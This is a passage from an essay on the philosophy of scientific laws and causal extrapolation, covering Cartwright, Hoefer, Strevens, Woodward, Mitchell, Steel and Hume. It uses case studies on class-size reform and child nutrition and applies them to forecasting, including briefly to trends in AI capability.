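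The banknote example shows that knowing every capacity involved isn't enough to predict what will happen. The coin that Cartwright drops from an upstairs window lands in her daughter's hands because the air hardly affects it. Nothing shields the banknote from the air in this way, and it isn't part of a stable arrangement that would make its path repeat. The example doesn't prove that the law fails, because some systems obey simple equations exactly and are still unpredictable when tiny differences at the start grow quickly. A pendulum hung from another pendulum is one such system, and a fluttering banknote may be another.

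Hoefer (2008), in *For Fundamentalism*, defends the view that Cartwright rejects. He believes that there are exact mathematical laws with which everything in the physical world accords, at all times and places. His best evidence is the hydrogen atom. An electron and a proton attract each other, so their capacities alone would lead one to expect a collision. The Schrödinger equation yields a stable atom instead, with energy levels at

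E = −13.6 / n² electronvolts, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

In the calculation, an electron that drops from the third level to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, and hydrogen does emit light of that colour. Hoefer argues that the equation explains this light and that talk of capacities adds little. He overstates the match when he calls the calculation exact, because the red line is several lines very close together. But physicists explain the splitting with a better equation, as he would expect.

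Hoefer then argues from induction that, since everything around us consists of the same few kinds of particle, and a hydrogen atom in a living room is much like one in a laboratory, the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern both. He thinks Cartwright comes close to saying that laws hold only where someone has shown that they do. To satisfy her, a physicist would have to derive the burning of petrol in a car engine from quantum mechanics, and a believer in universal laws doesn't need to promise that.

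Cartwright answers in the same volume that the two hydrogen atoms are not in the same situation, because different influences act on them. She accepts that a theory holds outside the laboratory as long as its concepts can describe everything relevant, but doubts that they always can. Physicists have often extended what their theories can describe. For example, they can add an electric field to the Schrödinger equation and correctly predict how it shifts hydrogen's spectral lines. This record favours Hoefer, but it includes only cases in which somebody found the right term to add.

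Hoefer doesn't believe that present-day quantum mechanics or general relativity is strictly true, and puts his faith in better laws to come. He concedes in a note that if physics were already finished, Cartwright's view would be the more accurate one.

Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, argue that explaining a regularity by the machine that produces it usually also relies on general principles that hold outside that machine. Newton's principles, for example, give a planet an elliptical orbit when the planet and the Sun are the only bodies. A branch laid across a rock becomes a lever, so the law of the lever applies to it. This sounds surprisingly like the covering-law account that Cartwright attacked in 1983, but she now counts among the covering laws those that state what a cause contributes rather than what actually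 happens.

Most useful regularities depend on how things are arranged, whoever is right about fundamental laws. Kepler's laws would fail if a passing star scattered the planets, while Hoefer's universal laws would still hold. Forecasters nearly always work with regularities like Kepler's.

### Hedges about unknown mechanisms

If a regularity depends on a machine that nobody understands, it isn't clear what it means to say that the regularity holds *ceteris paribus*. For example, "*ceteris paribus*, printing money causes inflation" might mean only that printing money causes inflation except when it doesn't.

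Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, proposes a way out. On his account, the hedged claim means roughly this:

When conditions O hold, printing money brings about inflation by way of mechanism M.

M is the mechanism the speakers intend, and O stands for whatever M needs to work. The conditions that start M have to be present, and nothing may interfere with it or undo its effect. If people hoard the new money in mattresses, O doesn't hold, so unchanged prices don't refute the claim. The speakers can refer to M without being able to list the conditions in O or explain how M works, much as people referred to gold before anyone knew what distinguishes it from other metals.

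Strevens's best example is the work of Henrietta Leavitt, who in 1912 reported on 25 stars of varying brightness in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. The brighter stars took longer to go through their cycle. In a modern form, the relation for these stars, the Cepheids, is

M = −2.81 × log P − 1.43

where P is the period in days and M here is the star's absolute magnitude, a scale on which lower numbers mean brighter stars. A star with a ten-day period comes out nearly four times as bright as one with a three-day period. Leavitt had no idea why the stars varied. Strevens suggests that her claim was about whatever caused the variation in those 25 stars, and so covered any other star with the same mechanism.

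Astronomers later found that some stars they had called Cepheids belonged to a separate, fainter type. As Strevens's account would suggest, they treated these stars as outside the scope of Leavitt's relation, not as evidence against it. But confusing the two types had misled them badly, and the estimated distance to the Andromeda galaxy roughly doubled once Walter Baade separated them. The original claim may have referred to the right mechanism all along, but astronomers still got wrong distances when they applied it to the wrong stars.

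A hedged claim can still be false on this account. For some years after the Second World War, unemployment tended to fall when inflation rose, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. In the 1970s both rose. A mechanism that produces the pattern does exist, but it works only while people's expectations about inflation stay constant. If the hedge could refer to that mechanism, the failed hypothesis would count as true. Strevens answers that economists had in mind the mechanisms actually at work in post-war economies, where expectations could easily change, so their claim was false. His answer assumes that their intentions were definite enough to settle which mechanisms they meant, which is doubtful for a pattern that many people used for different purposes.

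Sometimes there is no single mechanism to refer to. Before researchers knew of the two main types of diabetes, those who claimed that it raises blood sugar were unknowingly talking about two mechanisms. Strevens thinks such a claim can still be useful. But he regards the Victorian doctors' claim that hysteria causes insomnia as defective, rather than false, because the symptoms they grouped together had many unrelated causes. A speaker may not be able to tell in advance which situation they are in.

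Cartwright and colleagues largely accept Strevens's account of what a hedged claim means, but they point out that it doesn't tell anyone how to use one, because people can refer to a mechanism without being able to recognise it in a new place. In practice, they argue, people learn markers and cautions. A marker is a visible sign that the right mechanism is present. A gardener who wants an oak can recognise an acorn by its look without knowing anything about plant cells. A caution is a sign of damage or a rule for avoiding it. Gardeners learn not to plant acorns that still float after a day in water, and most people know not to rely on a leaking battery.

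This is a realistic account of how people manage with machines they don't understand. But most cautions come from earlier failures, so they offer little protection against new kinds. Markers can also mislead if a different machine looks the same from outside, as astronomers found with the Cepheids.

### When nobody has identified the machine

People may therefore rely on a regularity for a long time without knowing which arrangement produces it, or even that it depends on one. Cartwright's 1994 paper gives an example from telecommunications. A pulse of light normally spreads out as it travels along a glass fibre, until it runs into the next pulse and the message is lost. But the light also changes the optical properties of the glass in a way that squeezes the pulse. If the fibre's design matches the laser's power and frequency, the two effects cancel and the pulse keeps its shape over long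 distances. When researchers first tested the idea in 1980, the fibres and lasers available to them happened to match.

Someone who knew only those fibres might have concluded that pulses in low-loss glass always keep their shape, and a different laser could have proved them wrong. More observations with the same equipment wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Cartwright acknowledges that a more general theory of light and matter explains both this regularity and its limits. If a trend in AI is also the product of an arrangement, someone who extends it may have no such theory to consult.

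Pemberton and Cartwright conclude that people who know little about a machine also know little about where its regularity will hold. The ancient Romans knew that malaria was more common near swamps, and blamed the foul air. The regularity was a good guide to where not to live, but the machine behind it was mosquitoes carrying the infection from person to person. Mosquito nets can break the regularity while the swamp and its smell stay the same, and the regularity alone gave the Romans no reason to expect this.

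## Which changes a relation survives

People can sometimes find out which changes a pattern would survive without understanding everything that produces it. For example, a Roman who burned incense to sweeten the air beside a swamp would still have caught malaria, and might have concluded that the smell did not cause the disease. Some philosophers think the question of which changes a pattern would survive matters more than the traditional question of whether it is a law of nature or an accident.

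The traditional question is whether a relation is a law or an accident, but most of what scientists know outside physics is neither. Fertiliser makes plants grow taller, but only up to a point and only in some soils. This relation has exceptions, so it is not a strict law, but it is also not an accident, such as all the coins in somebody's pocket being dimes. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, therefore sorts relations by whether they would still hold if something changed. For him, a relation explains an outcome if people can use it to work out how the outcome would have differed under other conditions.

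### Interventions

Woodward's standard test is an intervention, an idealised experiment that changes one variable, X, to find out whether another, Y, depends on it. In a drug trial, X is whether a patient gets the drug and Y is whether the patient recovers. An intervention has to meet four conditions:

- It changes X, and the change in X is entirely due to it.
- According to the relation under test, this change in X should make a difference to Y.
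- It affects Y only through X. A trial breaks this condition if patients find out that they are getting the drug and recover because the news cheers them up.
- It is not correlated with other causes of Y. A trial breaks this condition if doctors give the drug to the healthier patients.

A natural event can meet these conditions as well as an experiment can. The definition uses causal words such as "affects", so it won't satisfy a follower of Hume who wants to explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this, but points out that nobody has to know whether X affects Y before applying the test.

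A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both. Woodward imagines someone who chooses high and low readings at random and fixes the dial at each with a nail. Storms then occur regardless of the reading. Similarly, carrying the barometer up a 100-metre hill lowers the reading by about 12 hectopascals, as might happen before bad weather, even on a fine day. People can therefore use a barometer to predict rain, but they can't prevent rain by changing the reading.

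By contrast, the relation between the temperature and pressure of a gas in a sealed steel bottle doesn't depend on how the gas is heated. Heating the bottle from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by about a tenth, whether the heat comes from a flame or hot water.

A relation is invariant under a change if it would still hold when that change occurred. On Woodward's account, a relation counts as invariant only if it would hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. Holding under changes in other things is not enough, because accidental relations do that too. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket are dimes, that will still be true if Mars moves or China gets a new leader. But it will stop being true if someone puts a penny in the pocket, because the penny won't become a dime.

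### Degrees of invariance

Relations that pass this minimum test can still differ greatly in how many changes they survive. Woodward takes an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests could show very accurately how the car's speed depends on how far the driver presses the pedal. But a hill, a headwind, different fuel or dirty spark plugs would break that relation. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations stay as they are. The laws of heat and friction have much more autonomy, since they apply to each part of the engine whatever happens in the rest. Robert Lucas later argued similarly that an economic pattern seen under one policy may disappear when the government tries to exploit it, because people change their expectations.

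The relation between pedal and speed is still causal, since pressing the pedal makes the car go faster. A causal relation in social science can be just as narrow. Eric Veblen studied elections in New Hampshire between 1960 and 1972 and found that candidates did much better around Manchester if the city's newspaper, the *Union Leader*, covered them favourably. Going from below-average to above-average coverage went with a 22 per cent increase in the vote. For Woodward, saying that coverage caused votes means that the paper could have changed votes by changing its coverage. He doubts that the effect would have lasted if new owners had turned this very conservative paper liberal.

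Sometimes one relation is clearly more invariant than another. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is PV = RT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. The van der Waals equation adds two corrections:

(P + a/V²) × (V − b) = RT

The constant a accounts for the attraction between molecules, and b for the space they take up. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, both equations give a pressure of about 1 bar. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40, which is much closer to the real pressure. The van der Waals equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and in some conditions where the ideal gas law fails.

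Most pairs of relations can't be ranked this way, because each would survive a change that would break the other. Woodward thinks scientists then have to judge which changes matter in their field. Economists, for example, want their relations to hold when prices or people's information change, but don't worry about whether they would hold if the entire population had brain surgery.

### A line that fits perfectly and then fails

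Suppose that a plant's growth in centimetres, y, depends on the grams of fertiliser, x, and the litres of water, z, that it gets each week:

y = x + 2z

The gardener always gives half a litre of water for each gram of fertiliser, so z = 0.5x. Putting this into the equation gives

y = x + 2 × 0.5x = 2x

A plot of growth against fertiliser is a perfectly straight line with a slope of 2. Then the gardener installs a sprinkler that gives every plant 2 litres of water, however much fertiliser it gets. The equation for growth stays the same, but y is now x + 4, so the slope falls to 1.

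| Fertiliser (x) | Water under the old habit (z) | Growth under the old habit (y) | Growth with the sprinkler (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 12 | 10 |

A forecaster using the old line would expect 12 centimetres from 6 grams and get 10. Someone who checked only a plant with 4 grams would see no change.

The forecaster could not have foreseen the change in slope from the old records of x and y. Suppose there were a second garden where water makes no difference and each gram of fertiliser adds 2 centimetres. Its records of fertiliser and growth would be identical to those of the first garden, but its slope would stay at 2 after the sprinkler arrived. Measuring more plants wouldn't distinguish the two gardens, and neither would testing the line on plants left out of the original fit, because the gardener watered those in the same way.

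Even if the forecaster records the water, the equations y = 2x, y = x + 2z and y = 4z all fit perfectly as long as z is exactly half of x. To choose between them, the forecaster needs some plants that got water and fertiliser in a different ratio, perhaps from an experiment or from a season when the gardener had another habit.

The effect of raising x by one also depends on how x is raised. Woodward, in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, describes a similar system made of pipes. A chamber of salt solution feeds two middle chambers, and both feed a fourth. With suitable numbers, it behaves exactly like the garden. Suppose an engineer wants to raise the salt in one middle chamber. If the engineer adds salt at the source, the other middle chamber gets saltier too, and the salt in the fourth rises by 2 units for each unit of increase in the target chamber. If the engineer pipes the salt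 straight into the target chamber, the salt in the fourth rises by only 1 unit. Woodward takes the causal equation to be about the second method, provided the new pipe doesn't damage the old ones.

### Mitchell's scale

Sandra Mitchell would replace the division between laws and accidents with a continuum. In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Mitchell (2000) argues that all scientific laws depend on conditions that could have been otherwise, and ranks them by how stable those conditions are. The conservation of mass and energy, which as far as anyone knows holds everywhere, is near the top. Galileo's law of free fall is lower because its exact form depends on the mass of the Earth. A stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second on Earth, but only 0.8 metres on the Moon.

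Mendel's law comes lower still. It states that each of an organism's two copies of a gene gets into half of its eggs or sperm. The law had nothing to apply to before sexual reproduction evolved, and it still has exceptions, such as a gene variant in house mice that gets into far more than half of a male's sperm. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's generalization that all the coins in his pocket are copper comes at the bottom, because putting a quarter in his pocket would make it false.

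Philosophers usually call it a law that no ball of uranium-235 is more than 100 metres across, because that much uranium would explode. They often contrast this with the statement that no natural ball of gold on Earth is that large, which they usually call an accident. Mitchell points out that the statement about gold depends on how stars formed the elements and how the Earth took shape, so it is far more stable than the one about Goodman's coins.

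She distinguishes a relation's stability from its strength, meaning how surely one thing follows from another. For example, a carbon-14 atom has only an even chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, but almost nothing people do to the atom alters that chance. The generalization about Goodman's coins was strong, since it had no exceptions, but a single purchase could have created one.

According to Mitchell, people need more information to apply a relation when its conditions are less stable. A chemist can assume that mass is conserved without checking, but someone breeding mice has to find out whether they carry the unusual gene. Cartwright describes this "sliding scale" approvingly in *The Dethronement of Laws in Science*.

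Marc Lange thinks that laws differ in kind from accidents because, roughly, the laws would all still hold under any supposition consistent with them, which is not true of accidents. An accident can still survive a supposition that a law does not. Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, gives the example of a table on which all the wires happen to be copper. If copper were an insulator, the law that copper conducts electricity would no longer hold, but the wires, though useless, would still be copper.

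Lange may be right about this, but it makes little difference to forecasters. They don't need to plan for changes like copper becoming an insulator, and most of the relations they use would fail his test. They still need something like Mitchell's scale to distinguish more stable relations from less stable ones.

### Cartwright's case against invariance

In 1979 Cartwright opened her first paper on causality with a letter urging her to buy life insurance from TIAA, an insurer for college teachers. People with TIAA policies live longer on average than other insured people, but buying one wouldn't lengthen her life. She concluded that people need causal laws to know which actions will work. In *How To Do Things With Causes*, Cartwright (2009) called this argument badly flawed.

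Experimenters test for a causal law by changing one thing and holding the other causes fixed. People who act on the law nearly always change other things too, and may even stop the law from holding. Cartwright argues that most causal laws hold only locally. Pressing one lever makes a car accelerate, but few levers have this effect on whatever they are attached to. Many causal laws are also fragile, as when winding up a toy soldier makes it march unless the child winds it too hard.

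She also argues that a relation that isn't causal can survive the changes people actually make. A pilot steers by keeping a needle centred on a dial. The needle doesn't turn the aircraft, but the pilot can move it only by working the controls that do. Her husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, gave another example when he was retiring from Oxford and had an offer from Stanford. He assured her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She thinks he was right, because to get it he would have to become a professor in California, away from the damp air of the Thames Valley.

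Cartwright, in *Causality, Invariance, and Policy*, backs this up with simple probability theory. Suppose 60% of people with a certain policy reach the age of 85, and 40% of people without it. If a fifth of a town has the policy, 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% of the town will reach 85. If half the town has it, the figure is 50%. This calculation is correct as long as the 60% and the 40% stay the same, whether or not insurance causes long life. They might stay the same if people got their policies the way Hampshire proposed to, but they wouldn't if the company simply gave everyone a policy. Cartwright concludes that the prediction works because of invariance under the planned change, and that causation adds nothing once one has that invariance.

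People rarely know beforehand that a relation is invariant, because the usual statistical tests can only check whether it held in data already collected. This is why Cartwright says that "invariance is no rescue" and prefers to look for the nomological machine that produces the relation.

Much of this is compatible with Woodward's view, which requires a causal relation to survive some interventions but not every change a government or a child might make. Cartwright's criticism applies better to people who learn that something is a cause and assume it will work wherever they try it.

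Her claim that causal knowledge adds nothing is less convincing. If a passenger pushes the needle across the dial with a finger, the aircraft doesn't turn. Someone has to know that the controls move both the needle and the aircraft to work out which ways of moving the needle will turn the aircraft. With the same kind of knowledge, the insurance company can tell that giving away policies won't make anyone live longer.

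Cartwright's strongest point is that invariance is hard to recognise, as the garden shows. Woodward's best answer is that people can know they are well within a relation's range without knowing where the range ends. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, relied on Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism before anyone knew that the equations fail where quantum effects matter. This is reassuring for someone who stays in familiar conditions, but someone about to leave them has to do what Cartwright recommends and find out what produces the relation. Someone who learns about the gardener's watering habit also learns when the slope of 2 will hold, so looking for the machine is a way of finding out how far a relation is invariant.

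### Relations that last anyway

A relation can hold for a long time without being invariant under intervention. Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy, which depends on what would happen under various possible changes, from its persistence, which also depends on which changes actually occur. The slope of 2 in the garden could last for decades if the gardener never bought a sprinkler.

Such relations can be good for forecasting. Woodward imagines a museum that hangs all its paintings by Alfred Sisley in room 18. A visitor can use this pattern to find them, even though moving another artist's painting into the room wouldn't make it a Sisley and a new curator could easily end the arrangement.

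The plots of AI capability against release date are also of this kind. If a company held back a finished model for a year, the delay wouldn't lengthen the tasks the model could complete, so the date fails Woodward's test much as the barometer does.

How long a relation has held is a poor guide to which changes it would survive. Cartwright discusses a study by Daniel McFadden and other economists of health and social status among elderly Americans. They looked for correlations between health and status with other likely causes held fixed, then checked whether the estimated relations stayed the same throughout the period of the data. They regarded this check as only a weak test of whether the relations would be useful for policy. If no similar policy changed during those years, the data couldn't show what changing one would do.

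Swedes drove on the left from the eighteenth century until 1967. A daily prediction that they would keep left would have been right tens of thousands of times in a row. In 1963 the Swedish parliament voted to switch to the right, and the whole country did so on 3 September 1967. Someone who watched only the traffic would have had no warning of the change, which people who followed politics had known about for four years.

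## Carrying a causal finding from one setting to another

Driving on the left was only a convention, so a vote could end it. But a relation that experiments have shown to be causal can also fail in another setting. A finding has external validity if the same treatment would have the same effect outside the study that produced it.

Researchers' most trusted method for testing a treatment is the randomised trial, which assigns the treatment by lot so that the people who get it and those who don't should be alike on average in everything else. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, complains that supporters of such trials fail to distinguish three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial establishes only the first. Mexico's Progresa programme, for example, paid mothers who took their children for health checks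 and sent them to school, and about thirty countries now have similar schemes. Its founder, Santiago Levy, has said that such schemes will obviously fail in many of the places that want them, in some cases because mothers would have to visit clinics that don't exist.

### What else a cause needs

A clinic within reach is a support factor, meaning one of the other things that a cause needs in order to work. Cartwright shows where support factors enter a trial by writing the causal law behind it as

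Y = a + b × X + W

In a trial of small school classes, Y is a pupil's test score, and X is 1 for a small class and 0 for a large one. The terms a and W cover whatever affects the score independently of class size. The term b is the number of points that a small class adds for this pupil. It depends on all the support factors, so it differs from pupil to pupil even though it looks like a constant, and the trial reveals only its average.

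Suppose a small class adds 10 points if the pupil has a qualified teacher and a proper classroom, and nothing otherwise. If nine in ten pupils in a study have both, the average gain is 9 points. In a district where only half the pupils have both, the average gain will be 5 points, even though the same law holds there. The study's average alone isn't enough to distinguish this law from one in which a small class adds 9 points for every pupil.

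The usual advice is to rely on trials from places similar to one's own. Cartwright objects that this is vague, because people rarely know which similarities matter. The Moving to Opportunity experiment helped American families in public housing move to better neighbourhoods. The researchers warned that their results applied only to people like the participants, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s and were organised enough to apply. Cartwright asks why they did not also mention where the cities were. She also thinks the advice is wasteful, because a district that knows the support factors can put small classes where they will help most and get better results than the original study.

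In their book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie replace similarity with a three-step argument. As a World Bank blog summarises it, the argument is that the policy worked somewhere, that it can play the same causal role here, and that the support factors it needs are present here for at least some people. Cartwright and Hardie illustrate the argument with two well-known disappointments.

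### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

Tennessee tested small classes between 1985 and 1989 in an experiment called Project STAR. Von Hippel and Wagner call its design exemplary in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*. In each of 79 schools, the researchers randomly assigned kindergarten children and their teachers to a class of 13 to 17 pupils, a class of 22 to 25, or a class of 22 to 25 with an aide. Almost every child (99.7%) joined the assigned class. The aides made no difference, but the small classes raised reading and maths scores by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

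In 1996 California offered schools $650 for each pupil from kindergarten to third grade in a class of 20 or fewer. Classes in those grades had averaged nearly 30. *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002) reports that the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46% in three years, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8% to 12.5% by the second year. Schools turned rooms used for special education, music and childcare into classrooms. In a survey cited in *Education Reform in General Equilibrium* (Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan, 2018), 80% of the principals who had not yet reduced their classes gave lack of space as the main reason.

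Cartwright and Hardie conclude that the policy didn't work in California because two support factors were missing, enough room and enough qualified teachers. Tennessee had run its experiment only in schools that had both.

The shortages were real, but the evidence that they ruined the policy is weak. Bohrnstedt and Stecher called their own results on achievement inconclusive. California had no state-wide test until the 1997–98 school year, so they had no earlier scores to compare, and by 2001 almost every school had small classes. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, got round part of this problem by comparing different grades and years within the same school. They found that taking ten pupils out of a class raised average maths scores by about 0.10 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.06. A first-year teacher lowered scores by about as much.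 They then worked out what the actual changes in class size and teaching staff between 1995 and 1997 would have done to maths scores:

| Effect on maths scores, in standard deviations | All schools | Schools with mostly poor and minority pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes | +0.126 | +0.114 |
| Less experienced teachers | −0.007 | −0.009 |
| Fewer fully certified teachers | −0.003 | −0.006 |
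| Total | +0.116 | +0.099 |

The loss is small because most classes didn't get a new teacher. If a first-year teacher lowers a class's average by 0.10 and seven more classes in a hundred have one, the overall average falls by only 0.007. von Hippel and Wagner cite this study for their claim that underqualified teachers cancelled California's gain, but by its totals about nine tenths of the gain remained. An earlier version, Jepsen and Rivkin's *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, found that worse teaching offset the benefits "partially or, in some cases, fully" in schools with mostly black pupils. The claim may therefore hold for some schools but not for the state as a whole.

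Jepsen and Rivkin warn that experience and certificates explain little of the difference between good and bad teachers, so the real loss could be larger. They checked whether teachers who started in years of heavy hiring did worse than others, and found no clear pattern. But the heaviest hiring came before their test data began.

It isn't even certain that California did much worse than Tennessee. von Hippel and Wagner describe a formula that Gene Glass and Mary Lee Smith fitted to earlier experiments. For those lasting more than a semester, it puts the gain at

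0.45 × ln(pupils in a large class / pupils in a small class)

Cutting a class from 22.5 pupils to 15 or from 30 to 20 divides its size by 1.5, so the formula gives 0.18 for both. Jepsen and Rivkin's estimate of 0.10 is well below that, and it would be smaller still in Tennessee's units, because it is measured against the spread between schools, which is narrower than the spread between pupils. Since they held teachers' experience and certification fixed, the shortage of qualified teachers is unlikely to explain the gap. They suggest that trouble finding classrooms, or combining grades to keep classes small, may have reduced the benefit. However, Gilraine and colleagues estimate a direct gain of 0.11 in maths and consider it nearly identical to a published estimate from Project STAR. California is therefore a poor example of a policy that failed for lack of support factors, though the schools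 there clearly lacked some.

### Feeding children in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project covered the rural districts of the Indian state with the worst nutrition, home to about nine million people. It provided extra food and health measures and taught mothers how to feed children well on little money. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then modelled a project on it. Cartwright cites an assessment by Save the Children, which found after six years that malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in areas without it. Yet mothers and other carers in the project areas knew more about feeding children than those elsewhere. *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, the World Bank's evaluation, credits the Bangladesh project with "a small role,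 if any" in the country's progress on nutrition.

In Bangladesh, the missing support factor was the mother's control over food. Men do the shopping in rural areas, and a wife who lives with her mother-in-law generally defers to her at home. Families also often gave the child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which someone else then ate.

Cartwright doesn't class this as a missing support factor, because the project supplied both lessons and food. She thinks Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh may well share a causal law, but the law is about teaching whoever controls a child's food and giving the child more to eat overall. Teaching mothers and handing out food did that in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. Rol and Cartwright (2012) argue more generally, in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, that researchers often describe a cause too concretely for it to carry over. Whether or not this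 case counts as a missing support factor, a planner has to find out who decides what the child eats.

This diagnosis is plausible, but nobody tested it by experiment. The best evidence for it is that, in the more conservative areas, women living with their mothers-in-law were less likely to take part. But they are a sizeable minority, so mothers-in-law alone can't explain why the project made no difference on average. Cartwright also gives no figures for who controlled food in Tamil Nadu, where some wives live with their mothers-in-law too. Her accounts of the programme also differ, since mothers receive food in the 2012 paper, while Pemberton and Cartwright describe financial assistance, which could be diverted in a different way.

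### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers want to apply a causal finding from one population to another, but the two probably differ in ways that affect the result. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book on the subject, *Across the Boundaries*. The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two populations.

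A more careful planner would first check that the same mechanism is at work in both places. But it is hard to see how officials in Bangladesh could have checked this without already knowing how lessons and food affected children there, and if they had known that, they wouldn't have needed the result from Tamil Nadu. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. He calls this comparative process tracing, and his main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on crops such as peanuts. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers didn't find this effect in mice, and they couldn't ethically test it on people. Toxicologists knew that species often differ in how they break a poison down, so they compared that stage. The first phase of the breakdown was similar in mice,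 rats and humans. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The remaining poison damaged DNA in the same way in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude, without following the whole process in a living person, that rats were the better guide to humans.

Researchers can shorten the comparison further by looking only at a late stage of the process, if any important earlier difference would also show up there.

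The Bangladesh project is a good test of the method. Mothers were supposed to attend the lessons and learn from them, families would then change what they bought and served, and children would eat more and grow better. Before expanding the project, officials could have measured everything that children in a few villages ate in a day, with and without the extra food. If the total hadn't risen, they would have known that a step had failed, even without knowing whether the cause was the father, the mother-in-law or a missing meal. They could also have consulted the anthropological literature, from which, according to Cartwright, the evaluator Howard White identified the mother-in-law effect.

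The method avoids the circularity here because both checks require far less than a full trial in Bangladesh. But the right stage is easy to pick in hindsight. Toxicologists have tested many chemicals on many animals and know where species tend to differ, while someone comparing families in two countries may have no such record.

Another limitation is that people can only compare the stages they have thought of. In California, officials could have counted spare classrooms and qualified applicants, but tracing the path from a smaller class to a better score would hardly have led them to consider private schools. *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms* (Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan, 2020) found that the reform drew about 37,500 pupils a year into public elementary schools, mostly from private ones. The change in pupils raised maths scores by a further 0.16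 standard deviations, more than the smaller classes did. Some of this gain came from the newcomers' own higher scores, but the researchers think well over half came from the newcomers' influence on their classmates.

A policy can also change the mechanism that planners studied beforehand. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everybody gained. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant again, so they rented combine harvesters and stopped hiring their poorer neighbours. An account of the village economy that was correct before the project would have been wrong afterwards. Similarly, California's class-size reform contributed to its own shortage of teachers by creating 25,000 new posts in two years. A single school that reduced its class sizes could have hired from the existing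 supply of qualified teachers, but the whole state could not.

### When the new setting is the future

*Causal inference and random trials* (2013) quotes Cartwright and Hardie's statement that causal principles "differ from place to place and from time to time". A finding can fail to carry over even within the same state after a short time. In the school year after Project STAR, its class-size experiment, ended, Tennessee began giving its 17 poorest districts money to cut classes to 15 students. Von Hippel and Wagner find no evidence that scores rose. The causal principle may not have changed, though. The districts seem to have received the money but apparently didn't hire the extra teachers, so classes may never have shrunk.

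For a forecaster, the future is the new setting. Officials in Bangladesh could have visited a few villages before expanding their project, but nobody can measure now what children will eat in five years. Steel's comparison needs few observations because it focuses on the late stages, which a forecaster can't observe.

Some of the inputs can be inspected in advance, however, because they already exist or change slowly. In 1996 California could have counted its spare classrooms and the students training to be teachers. Almost all the children who will start school in five years have already been born. Someone forecasting AI can similarly look at the data centres under construction.

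Under Steel's method, one would compare the years in which a pattern formed with the present, at the stages most likely to have changed. In the invented class-size trial, nine in ten pupils had the support factors and the average gain was 9 points. If a survey now finds that only seven in ten have them, the forecast should be 7 points, even if every past measurement was 9. This correction assumes that the survey covers the right support factors and that the share of pupils who have them won't change again before the forecast date.

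According to Cartwright, the econometrician David Hendry thinks economies change so quickly that an accurate causal model from yesterday will be wrong today, so he recommends forecasting instead with simple models that adjust quickly after a change. This makes sense for someone who forecasts every month and can correct mistakes easily. But such a model adjusts only once the change has affected the figures, whereas California could have foreseen its problem by counting classrooms before the first small class met.

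The two approaches can be combined. Pemberton and Cartwright advise forecasters to monitor whether the conditions a model depends on last through the forecast period and, if its predictions start to fail, to look for a cause such as a new technology or a change in tastes. Even a forecaster who has counted every teacher and classroom assumes that they will affect pupils next year as they did last year, which can't be proved by examining the present.

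## What justifies projecting any regularity

In 1739 David Hume questioned every expectation that a past regularity will continue, whether it concerns the effect of teachers on pupils or the nourishment in a loaf of bread. A person who has always found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to be nourishing too. Hume agreed that people expect this, but he asked what argument supports the inference from past loaves to the next one. The difficulty of finding such an argument is now known as the problem of induction.

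Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, lays out Hume's reasoning premise by premise. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who infers that the next loaf will nourish assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Only two kinds of argument could support this assumption: pure reasoning, as in mathematics, and argument from experience.
3. Pure reasoning can only prove something if denying it would be a contradiction. There is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes course and the next loaf is poisonous.
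4. Every argument from experience already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, so it would be circular here.
5. Therefore no argument supports the assumption, and the inference about the next loaf has no justification.

The assumption has an excellent record, since day after day the future has turned out much like the past, and most people want to resist the fourth step on that basis. But the record covers only days that have already happened, so applying it to tomorrow takes the same step from observed to unobserved cases that Hume asked about.

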